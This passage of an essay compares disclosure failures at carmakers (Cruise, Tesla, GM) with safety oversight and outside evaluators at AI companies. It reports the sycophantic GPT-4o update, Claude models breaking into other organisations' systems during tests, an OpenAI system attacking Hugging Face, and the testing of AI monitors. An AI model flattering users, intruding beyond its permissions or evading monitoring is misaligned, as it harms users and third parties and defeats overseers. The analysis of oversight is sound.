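The leaders then considered correcting what Cruise had told the press and decided against it. One employee summed up their position as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, and CNBC, ABC News and others published versions of it. Cruise did not delete the line from its talking points until 13 October.

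### The video calls

Six Cruise employees prepared for a call with NHTSA that morning. According to notes of the preparation, Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team decided to play the full video because they did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball". They prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about the movement but did not plan to raise it themselves, because Cruise's usual practice was to show a video and wait for questions.

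The call began at 10:30. Wood played the video two or three times from his home computer, and his internet connection kept freezing or blanking the picture. At least two participants recalled that he once paused it just after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. NHTSA's staff did not see the dragging, and nobody from Cruise told them about it. Afterwards someone marked the prepared question about the car's movement "[Not discussed]". Andrew Rubenstein, a Cruise lawyer who had been on the call, wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. He expected NHTSA to ask about the movement once the agency had the complete file.

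The call may have misled NHTSA more than saying nothing would have. NHTSA asked whether Cruise could tell that a pedestrian was trapped under the car. Wood said yes, and either he or an NHTSA official added that the last thing anyone would want to do was move with a person underneath. The remark was probably about the rescue, when firefighters had told Cruise to keep the car still. Weeks later, Cruise's lawyers worried that the agency might have taken it to mean that the car had never moved.

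At 11:30 Cruise held a similar call with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV has said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff on the call recalled playing the full version, again with connection trouble, but one agreed with the DMV. An examination of Wood's computer could not establish which version was played. Both sides agree that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

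That afternoon Wood played the video to San Francisco's fire, police and transport officials, and this time the connection worked. A fire official noticed the second movement and asked to see the video again. When someone asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, Cruise's staff said yes. One employee present had never seen the full video and described the moment as a "jolt of lightning". The dragging was obvious to people who could see the video, so the failed connection on the earlier calls was important.

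### The report that left out the dragging

Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video at 1:40 p.m. on 3 October. Less than an hour later, it filed its written report, which did not mention the dragging. The order required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote the report. He sent the draft for approval to Fenrick and Rubenstein, who did know. Before filing, Cruise changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and removed a line saying that the car was undamaged. Nobody discussed adding the car's second movement. Some staff later said they had thought NHTSA wanted an account of only the collision, which is hard to reconcile with the word "post-crash".

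The paralegal could also decide by himself whether the ten-day report needed changes. He asked colleagues for any updates on the crash, and in particular on the woman's condition. One of them replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news about her. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, and on 10 October Cruise told NHTSA in writing that there were no updates.

By then *Forbes* had reported the dragging, after hearing about it from a San Francisco politician. Cruise did not correct its account to NHTSA until its 30-day report on 3 November, after GM urged it to. Rubenstein thought the correction unnecessary because Cruise was about to describe the movement in a recall filing.

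The DMV had learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software.

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a mistaken belief that the video would "speak for itself". Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day and answered the city officials' questions truthfully. A company planning to hide the dragging from the DMV would hardly have shown it to other agencies that could pass it on.

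That is persuasive on whether there was a plan, but it doesn't explain why Cruise's staff kept quiet after the video failed. Rubenstein knew within hours that NHTSA had not seen the second movement, and could have told the agency in a one-line email. Employees also told the firm, some of them secondhand, that colleagues had been relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging. Most likely, staff were willing to answer questions about the dragging but were content not to be asked.

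The inquiry had the usual limits of commissioned work. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. GM eventually pressed for a fuller report, but the omission leaves it unclear what GM's own managers had known or said in the weeks before.

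Ten months later, in November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that it had charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence the crash investigation. Cruise admitted the charge under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. The prosecutors agreed that technical problems had disrupted the video call, but they based the charge on the written report, which Cruise had not corrected after ten days.

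Cruise's admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent, much as GM's admissions in 2015 were hard to reconcile with the Valukas report. Cruise had summarised the finding more narrowly, as applying to the "oral briefings on October 3", and if it is read that way, both can be true. But prosecutors did not say in their announcement which employee had the intent. The paralegal who wrote the report cannot have had it if he truly knew nothing of the dragging.

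Under the categories used for the carmakers, Cruise's conduct was mostly delayed disclosure, because people with the power to tell regulators knew and put it off. Some information was also not passed up the company. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, says he went into the DMV meeting unaware of the dragging, about five hours after colleagues had begun discussing it in large meetings. The law treats the written report as a false record, though nobody invented anything in it. Cruise came closest to outright falsification when its communications staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line after they knew it was untrue. A Cruise communications executive defended withholding the details from journalists, writing that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

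The penalties were small.

| Authority | Penalty | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Corrective plan and quarterly meetings for two years, with an optional third |
| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000 | Safety compliance programme and annual reports for three years |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Settlement over what Cruise had told the commission |

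The Products Liability Law Reporter gives the terms of the NHTSA order, and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports the commission's fine. In the order, Cruise told NHTSA it had reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four to add necessary details. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines. It cut 24% of its staff that December, and 11 employees involved in the briefings left. The DMV could take away the permits because Cruise needed its permission to operate. American carmakers need no such permission to sell ordinary cars, so NHTSA has no comparable permission to withdraw.

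The recording made the dragging hard to hide for long. Dozens of employees had seen the evidence by morning, and one engineer warned colleagues that outsiders could discover the dragging by comparing the shorter video with social media pictures of the car's final position. Cruise still controlled which agencies received the recording and when. It sent the recording to NHTSA within hours, to the DMV after ten days and to the utilities commission after 16.

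### The missing file in the Benavides case

The Cruise crash happened on a busy city street, and several agencies asked for the video within days. After the Tesla crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, her family and an injured man had to sue to get the data.

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Benavides, 22, was standing beside the Tahoe with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was seriously injured. The Tesla's driver, George McGee, had switched on Autopilot and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed.

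At the trial in Miami in 2025, the plaintiffs said the car had sent Tesla a file of video and other crash data within minutes of the collision and then deleted its own copy. They accused Tesla of withholding the file for years while saying it did not have it. Their experts found traces of the upload in the car's Autopilot computer and recovered the data, which the plaintiffs used to show what the system had detected before the crash. Tesla accepted that the file had existed on its servers but denied hiding it. Its lawyers said the company had not realised it had the data, and had been clumsy but had not withheld it deliberately.

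On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The claims were for defective design and failure to warn, so the verdict is not a finding that Tesla concealed the file, though the evidence about the file may have influenced the jurors. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. At the end of August it asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

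If the plaintiffs are right, Tesla knowingly denied having evidence of what its system had done, which would be close to falsification. If Tesla is right, its servers held a record that its lawyers did not know about, much as Honda's law department held injury claims that never reached the office writing its reports to NHTSA. Outsiders cannot tell these two situations apart until somebody proves that the file exists. In this case, proving it took a forensic examination of the car's computer, which few injured people could afford.

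### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's reports under the standing order because Tesla had submitted many of them several months or more after the crashes. The order required each report within five days of the company receiving notice of the crash. Tesla told NHTSA that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the fault. NHTSA set out to check that explanation and whether any reports were still missing or incomplete, but opening the inquiry did not mean it had found that Tesla hid anything.

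A data fault is a believable explanation, since errors in reporting systems had also kept many deaths and injuries out of Honda's and Fiat Chrysler's reports. Tesla would then have failed to pass on knowledge without deciding to delay, but that might not excuse it under the order. Notice includes reports from the vehicle itself, so a company could arguably have notice of a crash once the car's data reach its servers, even if no employee has looked at them.

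The reports that companies do file have also contained errors. NHTSA notes on its crash-data page that some companies listed Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa, under earlier versions of the order. Police or a newspaper will usually learn of a fatal crash, but they are much less likely to know whether the car was driving itself 30 seconds earlier. NHTSA still depends mainly on the company's data for that.

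## What the car cases imply for safety teams in AI companies

When a robotaxi hits someone, police, bystanders and other cars' cameras may each record part of it. But a company that develops advanced AI tests its models on its own computers, so often only its staff can see what a model did. The large developers have safety teams that find and assess hazards in their own company's product. The car cases are a reason to ask whether such a team can stop a release, reach the board or tell someone outside the company.

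Courts and legislators have begun to treat AI as a product, like a car. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. The judge allowed claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI.

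Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers a comparison with banks. In a September 2026 essay, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, citing the supervisors regulators sometimes station in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the passage and rejects the comparison. A bank supervisor has the state's authority, while Anthropic can withdraw its evaluators' access. American AI developers are closer to carmakers under the 1966 Act, since no federal law requires official approval before a release, though AI developers have far fewer binding standards to meet.

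### Who can stop a release

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explained in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework who decides whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on severe risks and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision and may accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

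Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made decisions together and informed the board. Staff could tell the officer anonymously if they thought the company was breaking the policy. Anthropic has since revised the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on governance changes and on a review done before the company starts using a new model internally.

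Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 is vaguer about who decides. If a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, a governance body within the company must approve its safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before general release. The framework mentions several internal councils that could give this approval but does not specify which executive could overrule them.

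At OpenAI and Anthropic, nobody would have to spend 70 days looking for a decision-maker, as Valukas did at GM. But OpenAI's safety staff are in much the same position as GM's product investigators, who understood a fault best but had no vote. OpenAI's decision-maker is also responsible for the company's revenue and its race with competitors. Anthropic's arrangement is stronger on paper because a second person shares the decision. But that person is also a senior executive, and a lower-ranking researcher still has to persuade him.

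These policies also apply mainly to severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They mostly don't cover a chatbot that is bad for its users.

### The GPT-4o update and the stalling Cobalt

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. A week later, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

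OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures at once, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this score and other changes together weakened the effect of the score that had limited flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement when staff tested it alone. GM's engineers similarly missed the danger to the Cobalt's airbags because they considered the ignition switch on its own.

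Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the updated model's abilities and behaviour, as well as safety tests that could block a launch but mostly covered harm by malicious users. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the old version. Expert staff talked to the model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks".

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery. Staff had been discussing the risk for a while, though, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of what it called its testers' "subjective flags". It launched the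 update and has since called that the wrong decision.

The testers' warning reached the people who could act on it, so the failure was closer to an unrecognised hazard, and to GM's treatment of stalling as an inconvenience, than to knowledge not passed up. At both companies, how staff classified the problem largely determined what they did about it. GM's engineers considered a stall a nuisance, so they asked whether a remedy made business sense. OpenAI treated the model's personality as a question of quality, so a few uneasy experts could not outweigh a trial in which users liked the model. If OpenAI had already listed flattery among the faults that block a launch, somebody would have had to test for it.

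GM still did worse than OpenAI. One of its managers had identified the loss of power steering and brakes as a potential danger, and its engineers could reproduce the fault with a knee, but the company took nine years to recall the Cobalt. OpenAI's testers were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

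Comparing user ratings is a particularly bad way to look for harmful flattery in a chatbot. A driver whose engine cuts out on the motorway complains to the dealer. Warranty claims could make a deadly fault look like a modest expense, but they did not make it look like an improvement. Someone whom a chatbot flatters, however, may well press the thumbs-up button, so the more harmful version can get the better score.

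All of this is OpenAI's own account, and it deserves the same caution as the chronology in a carmaker's recall filing. The company did not say who made the decision, how many testers had doubts or what exactly they wrote. It was also explaining a fault that its users could see.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability, personality problems and made-up facts as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. This gives expert testers' judgement more weight, but they still have no vote on the launch. The promise would be tested if these experts disliked an update that users loved, though outsiders would rarely hear about it if OpenAI held the update back.

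Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. The allegations do not yet establish what OpenAI's staff knew. If the cases go far enough, the states' lawyers can demand internal documents, which is how outsiders learned much of what they know about the Pinto and Ford's ignition modules.

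### What AI companies must report

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the nearest American equivalent to a carmaker's duty to report defects. Developers of the most powerful models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

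A critical safety incident under SB 53 is much narrower than a safety defect. NHTSA can act on a defect before anyone is hurt, but losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, provided this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The GPT-4o update would almost certainly not have qualified.

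Some events that are more alarming might not qualify either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Nobody is known to have been injured, so the events probably fell outside most of California's definition. Anthropic notified the affected organisations and published its findings anyway.

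SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Takata's objectors included a production engineer, and someone in a similar job at an AI company might have to rely on California's general protections for employees who report illegal conduct. SB 53 offers no reward, unlike the federal law for vehicle whistleblowers.

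Its rules on internal reporting may do more good. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the concerns to officers and directors every quarter. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked Anthropic about its whistleblowing policy in late 2025, the company referred it to a web page and said it expected to share more soon. California now requires such a policy. A quarterly report to directors could have shortened GM's delay over the ignition switch, if anyone had felt safe enough to raise the problem.

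New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it has no whistleblower protection of its own.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Its definition of a serious incident is wider than California's and includes serious harm to property or the environment. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

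These laws depend on a company recognising an incident and deciding that it meets the definition. None of them gives a regulator anything like the quarterly counts of complaints and claims that NHTSA receives.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw only a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety research company Apollo Research, argues that this is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. Apollo points to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of the finished model could have caught it.

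METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had some earlier access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to METR's list of its work, its staff have also spent three weeks at a time trying to defeat Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and found new weaknesses in both.

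Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The company raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on some of the examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

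Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed some wording in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check the company's argument but could not search its files for what it had missed.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, much the same gap that left NHTSA depending on carmakers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto their reports under the new terms, as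 Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) noted, but it can still require redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the confidential details might help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed this evidence and how far its findings depended on it.

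Readers still learned details that Anthropic had not published. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and included the statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

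The figure matters because Anthropic uses thresholds of this kind as early warnings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Carmakers and NHTSA have had much the same dispute about when a company "should have determined" that it had a defect. METR can say whether it thinks Anthropic decided correctly, which the monitors at Toyota and GM had no authority to do.

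METR's involvement also led Anthropic to find an incident that its own search had missed. Anthropic had identified the first three intrusions by Claude by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had overlooked and found a fourth incident in it, dating from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's staff went back to their files because an outside group was about to read them, whereas GM's investigator, who had missed deaths in the Saturn Ion, looked again only after the press criticised the first recall.

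### OpenAI's narrower terms

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later that month the company published principles for outside assessors, which included giving it time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Security researchers commonly allow this, and it makes sense if the fix takes days. But GM also wanted a repair ready before it told NHTSA about the ignition switch, and it waited more than a year.

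On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and each has its own task. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this sounded much like contract work, though he welcomed the programme and the choice of partners.

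Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which the nonprofit's staff examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. OpenAI must approve the staff, and Transluce takes no payment. Transluce can see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. OpenAI can also ask it to redact non-public information. The full findings go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can take complaints there directly. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

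The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because the Hugging Face incident began long before any release. But an unredacted report to the board is more than Cruise's or GM's directors had when they needed it, and it would make it hard for the board's members to say later that nobody had told them.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models undermine the controls on them, and for anything in training that rewards this behaviour. OpenAI is not allowed to ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

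Apollo's dealings with employees are more restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

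These terms would have done little to help a worried engineer at GM in 2012. If she had told an assessor about the ignition switch, GM could have declined to confirm it. The assessor would then have had to check her claim by measuring switches from a salvage yard, which is possible with a car but may not be with an AI system. The monitors at Toyota and Takata could at least hear from staff directly.

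Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

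Gyges doubts that any of this can work, even at Anthropic. He argues that METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would often have to give up an audit. Gyges's criticism is a fair objection to calling METR a regulator, but METR's findings still have value, since its evaluators have publicly contradicted Anthropic on points that mattered to the company. The Valukas report and Quinn Emanuel's report on Cruise also came from firms with ties to the companies they examined, and both remain among the best sources on what happened.

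The bigger weakness is that the access is voluntary. Takata and Honda accepted outside monitors and auditors under orders they could not simply cancel, but OpenAI and Anthropic can decline to renew an arrangement just when it becomes uncomfortable.

### Where the comparison breaks down

GM's ignition switch had a torque specification, and anybody with the right instrument could show that the switch fell short of it. Nobody has a comparable figure for whether a model would deceive its developers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that developers' safety claims are too general to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, would rather evaluators produced and published new evidence than audited what companies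 say.

If she is right, a duty to report "defects" would be hard to apply to the most serious AI risks. Courts can identify a defect in a car from the number of failures or a known engineering cause. For an AI catastrophe that has never happened, there are no failures to count, and researchers disagree about the cause. A safety researcher who reports that a model might one day escape control may be right, but a colleague who doubts it is not necessarily hiding anything. Delayed disclosure requires that somebody knew of the danger, and with AI it will often be unclear whether anybody did.

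That uncertainty also makes delay easier. A carmaker's engineers could always ask for one more study, even of a faulty part they could hold in their hands, and an AI company can keep studying a problem for much longer without looking unreasonable. The GPT-4o update and the intrusions by Claude were different, because they had already happened and staff could describe them. Rules for reporting such events are easier to write than a general definition of a defective model, and the existing laws could cover more of these events.

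AI developers also publish far more about their own hazards than carmakers ever did. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier meant to catch dangerous uses of its models. GM is unlikely to have published something similar in 2005. But companies that publish a lot still choose what to leave out, and in November Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR thought most important. Public safety was no reason to keep the design of a short plunger secret, but it may justify some of Anthropic's secrecy, because details about faster AI research could help competitors build dangerous systems sooner.

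Software is also much easier to withdraw than a car part. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, while millions of American cars still have recalled Takata inflators. A quick withdrawal limits the harm from a mistaken release, but it also makes it more tempting to release first and watch what happens. Withdrawal doesn't help once people have downloaded a model, since they can keep their copies. It also would not have undone the break-ins by Claude, which happened during tests, before anyone outside could have asked for a recall.
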